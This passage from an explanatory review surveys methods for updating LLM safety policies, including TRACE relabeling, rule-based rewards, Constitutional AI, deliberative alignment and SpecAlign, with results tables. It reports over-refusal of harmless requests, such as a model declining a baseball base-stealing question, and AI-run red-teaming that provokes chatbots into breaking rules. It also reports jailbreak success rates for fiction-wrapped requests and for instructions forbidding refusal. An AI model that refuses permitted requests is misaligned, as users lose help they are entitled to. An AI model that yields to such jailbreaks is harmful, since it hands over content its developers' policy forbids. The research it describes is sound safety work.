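TRACE saves human labor by moving nearly all the judgment to the grader, whose decisions can be hard. In the tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, the old policy listed 19 kinds of harm. The new policy, which Sen Sharma and colleagues print in full in their preprint, sorts them into four tiers of priority. It excuses some violations in educational, historical, therapeutic or journalistic contexts if the exception is "genuinely applicable", and it adds requirements on matters such as admitting uncertainty and citing sources.

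In one example, a user asks for step-by-step instructions for breaking into a university's grading system and describes it as a final project for a cybersecurity class. The grader has to decide whether an answer falls under the educational exception and reduce that judgment to a yes or a no. After the update, the model declined to help with the break-in and offered a way to learn about the same attack legally. It is harder to know whether the grader handled thousands of similar cases well.

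The grader that did the sorting was GPT-4o. In the code that Sen Sharma and colleagues released, GPT-4o also produces the labels for the comparison model, which they call the gold standard, and scores how often each finished model complies with the new policy. If GPT-4o misinterpreted an exception, both models would learn the error, and the scoring would count it as correct.

The gold standard is a model trained with DPO on data relabeled by GPT-4o, not by humans, although Sen Sharma and colleagues sometimes call it "full re-annotation". The relabeling swaps the answers in pairs whose order the new policy reverses and keeps the old order in all other pairs, even when both answers violate the new policy. If experts wrote new answers for those pairs, the resulting model might be considerably better.

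Sen Sharma and colleagues did test how TRACE copes with a less accurate grader, by flipping some of the sorting labels at random.

| Labels flipped | Full retraining | TRACE | U2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 70.2% | 55.8% |
| 10% | 69.9% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 61.5% | 54.7% |

The numbers are the share of answers that comply with the new policy. U2A is an older method that only suppresses unwanted answers. TRACE with a fifth of its labels wrong does better than U2A with none wrong, and its compliance falls less than full retraining's as errors increase. These error rates are close to the rates at which model labels disagreed with people's in the studies above. But random errors fall evenly on easy and hard cases and partly cancel out, whereas a grader that misreads one exception makes the same mistake every time the exception comes up.

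### Is it nearly as good as full retraining?

The preprint concludes that TRACE gets results "nearly matching" those of full retraining. This is fair for compliance with the new policy, which is 70.2% with TRACE and 73.8% with full retraining. But according to the grader, about three in ten answers still violate the new policy after TRACE, and about one in four after full retraining.

Human annotators saw a bigger difference when they compared answers from the three models, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that best followed the new policy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they preferred full retraining to TRACE in 68.2% of comparisons and TRACE to U2A in 81.8%. On a second, synthetic dataset, they preferred full retraining to TRACE in 74.6%. The logistic formula for reward models converts the PKU-SafeRLHF win rates into scores that put full retraining about 0.8 points ahead of TRACE and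 TRACE about 1.5 points ahead of U2A. By that measure, TRACE covers around two-thirds of the distance between U2A and full retraining.

The project page describes the 81.8% as the share of the gap that TRACE closes, but it is only the rate at which TRACE beat the weaker method. The preprint's 68.2% is also somewhat doubtful, because the preprint describes moving a model trained on the new policy back toward the old one, yet has annotators judge the answers by the new policy. The conference materials describe the expected direction, from old policy to new, and report the same win rates over U2A.

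The gap is widest when users try to get around the policy. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. Wrapping a harmful request in a fictional story succeeded 27.3% of the time against TRACE, 24.6% against U2A and 11.3% against full retraining. Adding instructions that forbid the model to refuse succeeded 19.7% of the time against TRACE and 12.8% against full retraining. The preprint's caption to these numbers describes TRACE's resistance as "nearly indistinguishable" from that of full retraining, which is wrong for the fictional stories because they succeeded more than twice as often against TRACE.

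TRACE's gains seem to come from its design and not just from access to a strong grader. On Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, ordinary DPO on the grader's labels reached 52.2% compliance with 20,000 pairs, while TRACE reached 55.9% with 5,000 pairs and 70.7% with 20,000. (It's unclear why ordinary DPO did so much worse here than the full retraining that scored 73.8%, since GPT-4o supplied the labels for both.) Compliance fell to 62.8% without the impact weights and to 58.1% when the method skipped the sorting and suppressed every pair. Without the loss on retained pairs, compliance rose slightly to 71.5%, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.2 to 64.1. The retained pairs therefore protect abilities unrelated to the policy, though not perfectly. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, TRACE averaged 78.2 against 81.4 for the original models, while full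 retraining lost almost nothing.

The results also suggest that TRACE works less well with less data. Compliance on Llama was 15 points lower with 5,000 pairs than with 20,000. The test policy affected every category in the dataset, but many real revisions change only one. In the health example, only 1,100 pairs conflict with the new rule, and none of the tests shows how well TRACE would do with so few.

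Some developers can't use TRACE because Sen Sharma and colleagues assume that the developer has the original preference data and a written version of the old policy, which a company that builds on someone else's model usually lacks. Even developers who have both can't use TRACE to supply the missing requests near the new boundary, so they still have to get pairs for those requests from annotators or a labeling model.

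## Editing the rules that score answers in training

Relabeling brings a revised policy into training through thousands of separate judgments about answers. Mu and colleagues tried to avoid most of that work with rule-based rewards (RBRs), which state the policy as short written rules. A grader applies these rules to the model's answers during reinforcement learning, and when the policy changes, the developer edits the rules. OpenAI has used RBRs since it launched GPT-4 and says that developers can update them quickly "without the need for extensive retraining".

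### From a policy to a reward

An RBR starts from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request". Mu and colleagues wrote 21 of them. They split the policy up because they found that language models judge a narrow question more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy.

Rules then rank answers by which propositions are true of them. In a simplified version for hard refusals, the ideal answer refuses without judging the user or providing any of what they asked for. An answer that refuses but judges the user ranks lower, and one that complies ranks last. The full version sorts answers into five classes. The same proposition can count for an answer under one response type and against it under another. For example, a soft refusal has to encourage the user to seek professional help, while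 a hard refusal should leave that out.

The grader is a language model that gets a short description of the policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to reply only "yes" or "no" to one proposition. The method uses the probability of "yes", so a doubtful case might give 0.6. These probabilities are the features of the RBR. Each of the five classes adds one more feature, the product of the probabilities of the propositions that define the class. Hard refusals have 20 features in all, soft refusals 23 and compliant answers 18.

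For an answer $a$ to a request $x$, the total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,a) = R(x,a) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,a).$$

Here $R$ is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained only on helpfulness data in the main experiments. The $\phi_i$ are the features, and each weight $w_i$ sets how many points a feature adds or takes away.

The developer fits the weights on synthetic comparison data. A language model writes four answers of different quality to each request, and the rules determine which should rank higher. If answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the pair contributes the hinge loss

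$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,a)\big).$$

The loss is zero when the better answer leads by at least one point, and it grows by one for every point the lead falls short of that. Because the loss uses the total reward, the right weights depend on the underlying reward model.

### What happens when a rule flips

In the tension headache example from the invented health policy, one answer refuses and the other lists rest, water and ordinary painkillers. Suppose the reward model gives the informative answer 2 and the refusal 1. The RBR has two features, "refuses" and "gives health information", and the grader is certain about both. Under the old policy, the weights are +1 for refusing and −1 for giving health information.

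| Rule and weights | Total for refusal | Total for informative answer | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, old weights (+1, −1) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 2) = 0 |
| New rule, old weights (+1, −1) | 2 | 1 | max(0, 1 + 2 − 1) = 2 |
| New rule, weights (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 2) = 0 |
| New rule, weights (−1, +1) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 + 1 = 3 | max(0, 1 + 0 − 3) = 0 |

After the flip, the totals are unchanged but the desired order is reversed, so the loss rises to 2. Reinforcement learning with the old weights would keep training the model to refuse.

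Zero weights are enough to fix this pair because the reward model already scores the informative answer a full point higher. They would not be enough if the reward model had been trained on old safety labels and gave, for example, the refusal 3 and the informative answer 1. The loss under the new rule would then be $\max(0,\, 3 + w_{\text{refuse}} - w_{\text{inform}})$, so the weight for informing would have to exceed the weight for refusing by at least 3. If the grader were also unsure, giving 0.9 where the truth is yes and 0.1 where it is no, the gap would have to be at least 3.75.

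### What one edit involves

Changing the rules is only the start of an update. The procedure that Mu and colleagues describe implies five pieces of work.

1. Someone rewrites the rules. If the revision moves requests from one existing response type to another, the rules for the new type already exist and the work lies in re-sorting the requests. A new response type needs a decision on each of the 21 propositions, and possibly some new ones.
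2. Someone revises the grader's prompts, which contain descriptions of the policy, and checks them on answers that people have labeled under the new rules. In their preprint, Mu and colleagues describe classifying the labeled answers, studying the mistakes and rewording the prompt, often several times for one proposition.
3. A language model generates new comparison data for the affected requests. In the 2024 experiments, about 300 requests per category, with four answers each, were enough to fit the weights well.
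4. The developer refits the weights, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and then measures how often the total reward puts a worse answer above the ideal one. This check comes before any expensive training.
5. The developer trains the chat model again. That means reinforcement learning and normally the supervised stage too, because the ideal answers in the comparison data double as demonstrations.

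OpenAI's phrase about avoiding extensive retraining therefore applies much better to the reward than to the chat model. Mu and colleagues estimate that running all the training stages for an open model with 8 billion parameters would take at most five days on 16 GPUs.

### The 2024 results

The main comparison used models about the size of GPT-4, trained on a much reduced mix of data. The first model used only helpfulness data. The second added the human safety labels described in the previous section. The third used the RBR and synthetic demonstrations instead of those labels. Reinforcement learning for the second and third models used the same 6,700 safety-relevant conversations.

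Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model produced them. The F1 score below is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Permitted requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| RBR | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The human-data model was the safest of the three, but it also refused harmless requests most often. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologized and declined.

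The helpful-only model scored 95.8 with no safety training, beating a model that had it. The mix of requests explains much of this. The evaluation had 283 requests that the policy allowed and only 70 that called for a hard refusal, so a model could do badly on the harmful ones and still score well. On 790 unsafe requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the helpful-only model avoided disallowed content only 69.3% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the RBR model and 99.8% for the human-data model. The RBR model's lead of 1.3 points over the helpful-only model in the first evaluation, which is about the size of the statistical error, therefore understates how much safer it is. The RBR model was somewhat less safe than the human-data model but made far fewer needless refusals.

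Mu and colleagues ran most of their other tests on mid-sized models, which used about 0.5% as much training compute. The automatic grader for these tests used different requests but some of the same propositions as the RBR, which could slightly favor the RBR.

| Mid-sized model | Hard refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.0% | 89.9 |
| Full human safety data | 93.8% | 85.7 |
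| Human safety data cut to 518 answers | 1.2% | 81.5 |
| RBR | 76.7% | 94.1 |
| Outdated safety data | 0.0% | 87.7 |
| Outdated safety data plus RBR | 75.2% | 94.2 |

The model learned the refusal style best from the full set of human data. Mu and colleagues had labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader for their rule-based reward (RBR), and when they cut the human data to the same size, the RBR scored more than 12 F1 points higher. They call this a ballpark comparison because different people labeled the two sets.

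The comparison is also rough because the researchers recorded whether each of 21 propositions was true of each of the 518 answers. That makes about 10,900 yes-or-no judgments for the RBR, compared with almost 27,000 ratings for the full human baseline. Checking whether an answer contains an apology is quick, so the RBR still saves a lot of labor, though less than the ratio of 518 to 27,000 suggests.

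### Adding rules on top of outdated data

The last two rows of the table most closely resemble a policy revision. Mu and colleagues used outdated safety data for both the demonstrations and the reward model. The resulting model had an F1 of 87.7 and never refused in the ideal style. In a second run, they kept the outdated demonstrations and added the RBR to the outdated reward model. F1 rose to 94.2, and 75.2% of hard refusals had the ideal style. The RBR worked almost as well here as when added to a reward model with no safety data.

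This is the most encouraging finding in the paper for a developer with many stale preference labels, because the rules outweighed the stale labels even though those labels stayed in training. The hinge loss makes this possible by setting the weights according to what the old reward model gets wrong, as in the headache example.

The paper is inconsistent about what else improved. According to the text, the outdated model over-refused heavily, and the RBR improved safety and reduced over-refusal by 10%. The appendix gives each model two scores, which rose with the RBR from 80.1 to 90.8 and from 96.8 to 97.9. The column headings place the ten-point gain in avoiding over-refusal, which matches the text. But the same headings make the human-data model excellent at avoiding over-refusal (99.3) and poor at safety (75.3), the reverse of everything else Mu and colleagues report about it, so the headings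 look swapped and the ten-point gain was probably in safety.

If the swap affects every row, the ten-point gain was in safety, and the outdated model hardly over-refused. The NeurIPS version has the same text and headings, so it does not settle the matter. The swap would not change F1, which treats the two scores alike, or refusal style, which has its own column. But it matters for policy revisions, because it determines whether the RBR corrected a model that was too strict for the current policy or too lax.

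### Does an edit reach everything at once?

Editing the rules updates a model with little work only if one edit applies to all the data, the grader applies the new rule correctly, and reinforcement learning then changes the model's behavior. Mu and colleagues list ease of updating among the advantages of rule-based rewards (RBRs), but none of their experiments edits an RBR from one version of a policy to the next and measures the result. Their outdated-data experiment added an RBR to a pipeline that had none, and they don't say which rule changes made the data outdated.

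In a passage that is missing from the published version, Mu and colleagues argue that a better grader prompt applies to all the data immediately, whereas better instructions for annotators may mean discarding labels and collecting them again. That is right for the grader's scores, since the grader scores every answer again. But the reward model and the demonstrations still reflect the old policy, and the tags that decide which rules apply to a request may also be out of date.

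New rules can make up for an outdated reward model only if they have enough weight. Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content, and 2.9% of hard refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying every weight by ten, with the same rules, raised the share to 67.5%. A developer who edits a rule and guesses its weight may therefore see almost no change.

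A linear formula is also limited because it adds the same number of points for a given feature on every request of the same type. If the old reward model prefers refusals by one point on some health questions and by six on others, weights that correct the second group will greatly overcorrect the first. The outdated-data run shows no sign of this problem, but old labels concentrated on one narrow topic could well cause it.

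### Does the grader read the new rule correctly?

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on their hand-labeled answers. Average accuracy on the propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, from smallest to largest. The largest grader was most accurate on threatening language (99.6%) and least accurate on whether an answer fully complies with the request (82.9%). That weakness is a problem when a new policy loosens a rule, because the grader then needs to recognize full compliance.

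The fitting uses the grader's actual output, so errors on single propositions matter less than they seem to. If a grader outputs "yes" for some proposition almost regardless of the answer, that proposition can end up with little influence. On permitted requests, the total reward put a worse answer above the ideal one in 5.4% of comparisons with the 75%-accurate grader, 1.5% with the 94%-accurate grader, and a third with the smallest grader. The trained models were about equally safe whatever the grader's size, but they over-refused less with larger graders.

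Language models have improved enough since 2024 that few graders today would miss an apology. A harder problem is whether a grader stops applying an old rule when the policy text changes. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, tested this on a reward model that receives the written policy along with each answer. They had trained it to respond to such changes by showing it the same answer under stricter and looser versions of a rule and teaching it to score the answer higher under the looser one.

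The test used answers that each broke a single rule. With the rule in place, the model labeled 84.3% of them unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered that share by only 12.5 points, to about 72%, even though the policy no longer mentioned such answers. Replacing the rule with an explicit permission lowered the share by 70.8 points, to about 13.5%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the remaining unsafe labels to a bias toward common safety norms from training. A developer that loosens the health policy should therefore state that general health information is allowed, not just delete the ban.

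### Reward models that take the policy as input

Jiang and colleagues built a model that uses neither propositions nor fitted weights. A reward model trained on labels, including the rule-based labels of Li and colleagues, needs retraining whenever the standard changes. Several groups have instead trained reward models that take the standard as text each time they score an answer, so that a developer could revise the policy by editing that text.

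Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, wrote 200 principles for judging text and used 50 of them in a benchmark. Existing reward models followed new principles poorly. Their own model did better; it gives its reasoning, then scores a whole group of answers under the stated principle. They also used it to train a chat model with written principles as the only guidance. The principles cover qualities such as tone, structure and conciseness. A rule favoring clear, jargon-free language has no exceptions to interpret, so success with such rules is weak evidence that the model could apply a policy that allows general health information but forbids individual doses.

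Graders seem to need specific training to apply policies with exceptions. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a safety classifier for AI agents. Its training data keeps an interaction fixed and changes a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy, which can change the correct verdict. A developer can't assume that an off-the-shelf grader has learned to handle such changes.

*BabelSafe* compares a classifier's performance on old and new rules. The classifier, which also gets the relevant rules as input, learned some rules in a first stage of training and others in a second, after a policy update. It did equally well on both groups. But when judging answers, as a reward must, rather than users' requests, it caught only about half of the violations in either group. Because the classifier had also trained on the new rules, the result doesn't show how it would handle a rule it had never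 seen.

The wording of a rule needs testing too. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that reward models barely improved when they wrote their own principles for judging answers. They improved more with principles that the researchers had filtered to keep only those that led to correct scores on answers with known labels. So even if a model drafts the rule, the developer still needs a small set of answers that people have labeled under the new policy. This is true of newer reward models as well, although they don't need propositions or fitting.

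### Does reinforcement learning carry the change into behavior?

A corrected reward has no effect until the chat model trains on it. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models keep learning after their first training, reports that the standard pipeline must be fully rerun to take in a later change. Using written rules removes label collection and reward model training from that rerun, but the chat model still has to go through reinforcement learning.

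Jiang and colleagues tried this on policies that their reward model had not seen in training, such as those of a film producer and a language-learning service. For each policy, they had a language model write 2,000 extra prompts, kept 1,024 and trained a separate copy of an open 7-billion-parameter model. They needed no new human labels or reward model. In the reinforcement learning runs, training against their reward model gave the best combined score for safety and helpfulness on every policy, usually because the resulting models were more helpful but somewhat less safe. On the language-learning policy, for example, training against an ordinary Llama model as the judge gave scores of 0.93 for safety and 3.0 for helpfulness, while training against their reward model gave 0.83 and 4.7.

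This is good evidence that a written policy can steer reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about revisions, because the model started with very little safety training. After a real revision, a model has to stop doing something that earlier training taught it.

Old habits could seriously hinder retraining, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model actually writes. If the model learned to refuse every health question under the old policy, it may almost never write the informative answers that now earn a high reward. Demonstrations of the new behavior help. When Mu and colleagues left out the synthetic demonstrations, F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.2 and the share of ideal hard refusals fell from 76.7% to 61.7%. Their starting model had no habit of refusing, so leaving out demonstrations could do more harm after a policy revision.

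Training can also overshoot and make a model too cautious. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, compare their method with others, including reinforcement learning with a reward model that reads the policy. On the largest of their three open models, reinforcement learning cut the average success rate of harmful requests and attacks from 23.9% to 3.5%, but the model's score on XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound alarming, fell from 96.4 to 86.2. The two smaller models each lost more than 12 points. Wu and colleagues also warn that training only on new material can make a model forget what it learned before, while retraining it on everything costs too much.

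### From hard refusals to safe completions

In 2025, with GPT-5, OpenAI changed the type of response it trained its models to give. Its earlier policy on illicit behavior based refusals on the request, so the model refused if a user sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of this working badly in o3, an earlier reasoning model. The model fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about igniting a firework compound at a distance, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same details.

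The revised policy evaluates an answer by whether it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a user may get a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable instructions. A user who states a clear intention to do harm still gets a refusal, even if the information itself is allowed. The model now chooses among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests an alternative.

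An RBR for the old policy would have worked against this change. For hard refusals, the rules of Mu and colleagues allow only a brief refusal, so an answer would have ranked lower for including the suggested alternative that the new policy calls for.

OpenAI replaced the reward instead of editing it. The new reward is the product $h \cdot s$ of two scores between 0 and 1. The score $s$ measures how well the answer follows the written specification for its category, with partial credit for minor violations, and $h$ measures helpfulness, including the indirect help of a good alternative. For example, a full set of dangerous instructions with $h = 1$ and $s = 0$ would get a reward of 0, a bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.1, and a general overview with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.6. In an RBR, a very helpful answer with disallowed content scores below a safe answer only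 if the weights are large enough, whereas here its reward is zero whenever $s = 0$.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. Human reviewers compared their answers to requests about illicit behavior. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's policy, so the result doesn't depend on a grader that shares the policy's assumptions.

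In the automatic grading, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. This result is less convincing because part of the gain comes from how the scale defines helpfulness. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, and a refusal with safety advice or an alternative gets a higher one.

OpenAI changed both the demonstrations and the reward between the two models. The demonstrations came from a model that was given the new specification, so the comparison can't show how much a new reward alone would have changed the model's behavior.

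## Regenerating training data from a revised specification

Editing a grader's rules changes the reward but leaves the old demonstrations unchanged. A developer can also prompt a language model with the revised policy text to write new demonstrations. Mu and colleagues did a little of this when they generated comparison data for their rule-based rewards. The methods below generate nearly all their safety data from the written policy, so a developer that revises the policy can regenerate the data.

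### Constitutional AI

The idea first appeared in Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which describes training a chat model to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm. People supplied only about ten principles in ordinary language and a few examples of how to apply them. One of the four reasons the paper gives for this method is to shorten the time between versions by "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels" when the objective changes.

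The first of two training stages starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which answers prompts that crowdworkers wrote to provoke harmful responses. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. Following fixed instructions, the model then points out what is harmful in its answer and rewrites it. In the rewrite, it calls the plan an invasion of privacy and warns of legal trouble. The model can repeat these steps several times, each time with a randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final answers.

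In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the better one according to one of the principles. This produces preference pairs like those from human annotators. Bai and colleagues mixed them with human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used it as the reward for RL.

If Anthropic had later changed a principle, the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses and the human helpfulness comparisons would still have been valid. A model would have redone the critiques, rewrites and comparisons, and Anthropic would have fitted a new reward model and repeated both training stages. The design should therefore meet its stated aim of avoiding new human labels, but Bai and colleagues don't list a test of this among their contributions. They tested whether the method works, and crowdworkers found the resulting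 models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback.

The principles were also much coarser than a content policy. The instruction in the wifi example covers anything "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and that a larger group should redevelop them. A revision that allows general health information but forbids individual doses makes a much finer distinction, so the 2022 results are weak evidence that a model can generate good data for it.

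### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI introduced its own method in December 2024 and used it to train its o-series reasoning models, including o1. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that earlier methods force a model to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". OpenAI instead taught the model the text of the policy, using a seven-step pipeline.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
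2. It assembles prompts and labels each with a safety category, such as self-harm.
3. For each prompt, it puts the specification text for that category into the system prompt. The model then writes out its reasoning and an answer. With the text in view, the reasoning refers to the relevant rules.
4. A grader that also has the specification scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
5. OpenAI deletes the specification text from the prompts. Each remaining example contains the user's request, the reasoning and the answer.
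6. It fine-tunes the model on these examples.
7. It runs RL on safety prompts, with the same grader supplying the reward.

The deletion in step 5 makes the model learn the policy. The reasoning in the training examples still refers to rules that no longer appear in the prompt, so the model can reproduce that reasoning only by storing the rules in its parameters. The trained model can then recall the rules without having the policy in its prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 an encoded message asking how to take untraceable payments for an adult website to avoid being found by the police. The model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and gives a brief refusal in the style the policy prescribes.

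The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* sums up deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". That is a fair summary of how OpenAI makes the data, although Bai and colleagues also used chain-of-thought reasoning when their model judged answers. The methods differ more in what the model trains on. In Constitutional AI, the principles guide the rewrites and comparisons, but only the results go into training, so the model never learns the text of the principles. In deliberative alignment, the training examples include reasoning that contains the specification's content. A developer that later changes its policy therefore has to replace what the model remembers of the specification as well as how it behaves.

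OpenAI's claims for the method are mostly about labor. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) write that the pipeline needs no human-written reasoning or answers, which lets OpenAI reserve human expertise for evaluation. They also write, "We anticipate OpenAI's policies will keep evolving", and see training on the current policies as practice for aligning models with any policy. OpenAI reported that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o, but those results come from training on one set of policies, not from an update. They don't show whether updates would be cheap, though the fact that no step waits for human answers suggests it.

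### What a one-paragraph edit reruns

OpenAI has a process for modifying individual elements of its Model Spec, so many updates probably change only a paragraph or two. Its description of deliberative alignment covers a single training run, but the dependencies between the steps show what such an edit would affect.

| Step | After a one-paragraph edit |
|---|---|
| Train the helpful-only model | Carries over, because it used no safety data |
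| Assemble and label prompts | Carries over if every request keeps its category |
| Generate reasoning and answers | Reruns for each category whose text includes the paragraph |
| Filter with the grader | Reruns for the same categories, with the new text |
| Delete the specification text | Reruns at almost no cost |
| Fine-tune | Reruns on the new examples and the unchanged old ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Reruns, with the new text in the grader's prompt |

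In the invented health example, the developer would regenerate answers to the 1,500 health requests and keep the rest of the safety data. The 200 requests with no acceptable old answer would get new answers too. The False Dichotomy can't arise because the developer isn't choosing between two old answers.

The edited paragraph may apply to more than one category. A paragraph on alternative medicine would probably appear only in the health text, but a new rule on the wording of refusals would appear in the text for every category that calls for refusals. The developer would have to regenerate the data for all of those categories.

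Prompts are a bigger problem because the pipeline generates answers only to requests the developer already has, so it would not add a missing boundary case, such as the parent's question about the dosing chart. A language model can write such requests, but somebody first has to notice they are missing.

If the developer does add the dosing-chart request, the generating model has to answer it using a paragraph that doesn't settle the question. It might read out the row in one sample and decline in the next, and the grader, which uses the same paragraph, could approve both. The training data would then reflect two incompatible rules or, if the model mostly responded one way, a rule that nobody at the company had chosen.

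The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a broader version of this objection in *On Deliberative Alignment*. Because the model helps produce its own training criteria and then judges its own outputs, a mistake in the setup can become entrenched and spread during training. People check the results only after the training loop has finished. Mowshowitz was mainly worried about much more capable models with bad goals, and thought the method worked well for ordinary safety rules. But the same structure also affects routine updates. If the grader misreads an exception, it lets the wrong examples through in step 4 and rewards the wrong answers in step 7, with no human labels at either step to check it against.

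### SpecAlign

*SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) aims to adapt an existing model quickly to a new or revised specification "without costly manual data curation or retraining", although its method does fine-tune the model.

The method splits OpenAI's Model Spec into separate rules, then samples between 8 and 13 of them to serve as a specification. For each specification, one language model plans how to get a chatbot to break a rule, a second writes the requests, a third answers them, and a fourth judges each answer. If the answering model breaks a rule within five turns, its answer becomes the worse half of a preference pair. The model being trained writes the better half, with the rules in its prompt. The finished pair contains only the request and the two answers, so the model learns from examples, as in Constitutional AI, without having to learn the text of the rules.

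Wang, Huang and colleagues built ten specifications this way, with 277 to 720 pairs each, and trained three open models on each. They measured compliance on separate test requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Model | Mean compliance before | Mean compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Compliance rose in all thirty combinations of model and specification. Generating one pair cost about 3.8 cents, so the data for one specification cost roughly $11 to $28. Over-refusal did not seem to get worse. On FalseReject, a test of whether models answer harmless requests, every trained model did better than its starting point. But most scores in these side tests are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that each test used only 59 prompts. If so, a typical improvement of 6.8 points in avoiding unsafe answers would amount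 to four answers.

This is good evidence that a few hundred generated pairs can make a model follow a short list of rules more closely. It is much weaker evidence about policy revisions, because the ten specifications are samples from the same document, and no rule in one reverses a rule the model learned from another. The starting scores also show that the models already followed most of the rules, so the training mostly strengthened existing behavior.

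Reversing a rule could also spoil the better response in each pair. The model being trained writes that response, and if it had learned to refuse every health question, it might refuse even with the new rule in its prompt, much as the reward model of Jiang and colleagues sometimes ignored an explicit permission. Deliberative alignment is less exposed to this problem because its answers come from a helpful-only model that never learned the old rule.

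Wang, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 broke the rules too rarely to supply enough bad answers for the worse half of each pair, so they used GLM-4.7, which was easier to provoke into breaking them. After a policy loosens, the bad answers a developer needs are mostly needless refusals, and a model chosen because it is easy to provoke may not produce many of those.

### Small datasets and strict filters

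Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, copied the data-generation half of deliberative alignment with public tools. They gathered 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left about 41,000. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then answered each request with the policy for its category in the prompt. GPT-4o scored every example for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the team chose 1,000 of those to balance topics and sources.

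Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on the 1,000 examples, without the RL stage, took 45 minutes on eight GPUs. Across the five reasoning models trained this way, the average rate of safe answers on four benchmarks rose by 40 points. Scores on reasoning tests such as mathematics and coding fell by 1.1 points on average.

Training on 1,000 examples is cheap, but the filter rejected 94% of what DeepSeek-R1 wrote. At that pass rate, a developer would have to generate about 2,200 examples to get 125 new ones for one of the eight categories. Today's models would probably pass more often, but the filter still matters because models trained on 1,000 lower-scoring examples were 12 points less safe than those trained on the best 1,000. The grader's interpretation of the revised policy therefore has a large effect on the result even before RL begins.

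It also matters whether the model being updated is a reasoning model. Wang, Tu and colleagues repeated the training with the reasoning removed, leaving only the answers. The table shows the average share of safe answers for three reasoning models and three ordinary chat models.

| Models | Before training | Trained on reasoning and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 45.6% | 92.7% | 74.3% |
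| Ordinary chat models | 82.4% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

For ordinary chat models, including the reasoning made the training data slightly less effective. A developer with such a model can still regenerate its data from the revised text, but may get better results by leaving the reasoning out, which makes the method more like Constitutional AI.

All 1,000 requests in STAR-1 are harmful, and the trained models showed signs of over-refusal. To reduce it, Wang, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests into similar but harmless ones and DeepSeek-R1 answer them, which gave 915 more examples after filtering. In two of the models, adding these examples raised the share of harmless requests answered from 68.9% to 78.1% and lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Generating the data from a specification doesn't remove the problem that Mu and colleagues had with human labels, because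 the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones still depends on which requests the developer uses.

A weak generating model can also damage abilities unrelated to safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used the same 41,000 requests to train six small chat models on reasoning written by seven reasoning models. Larger generating models did not reliably produce safer results, but a 14-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost about half its score on general tests. A developer that uses a small generating model to save money on an update could therefore end up with a much less capable product.

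### Long rules or worked cases

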